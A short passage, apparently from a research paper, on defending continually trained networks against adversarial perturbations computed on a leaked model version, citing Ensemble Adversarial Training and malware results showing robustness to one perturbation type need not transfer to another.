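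A defender who knows which version leaked can also compute perturbations on that version and include them in the next stage's training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* similarly used perturbations from other fixed networks, though not for a continual learner. The tester would then need a different attack from the one used in training, because the malware results suggest that a network can learn to resist one kind of perturbation and remain vulnerable to another.
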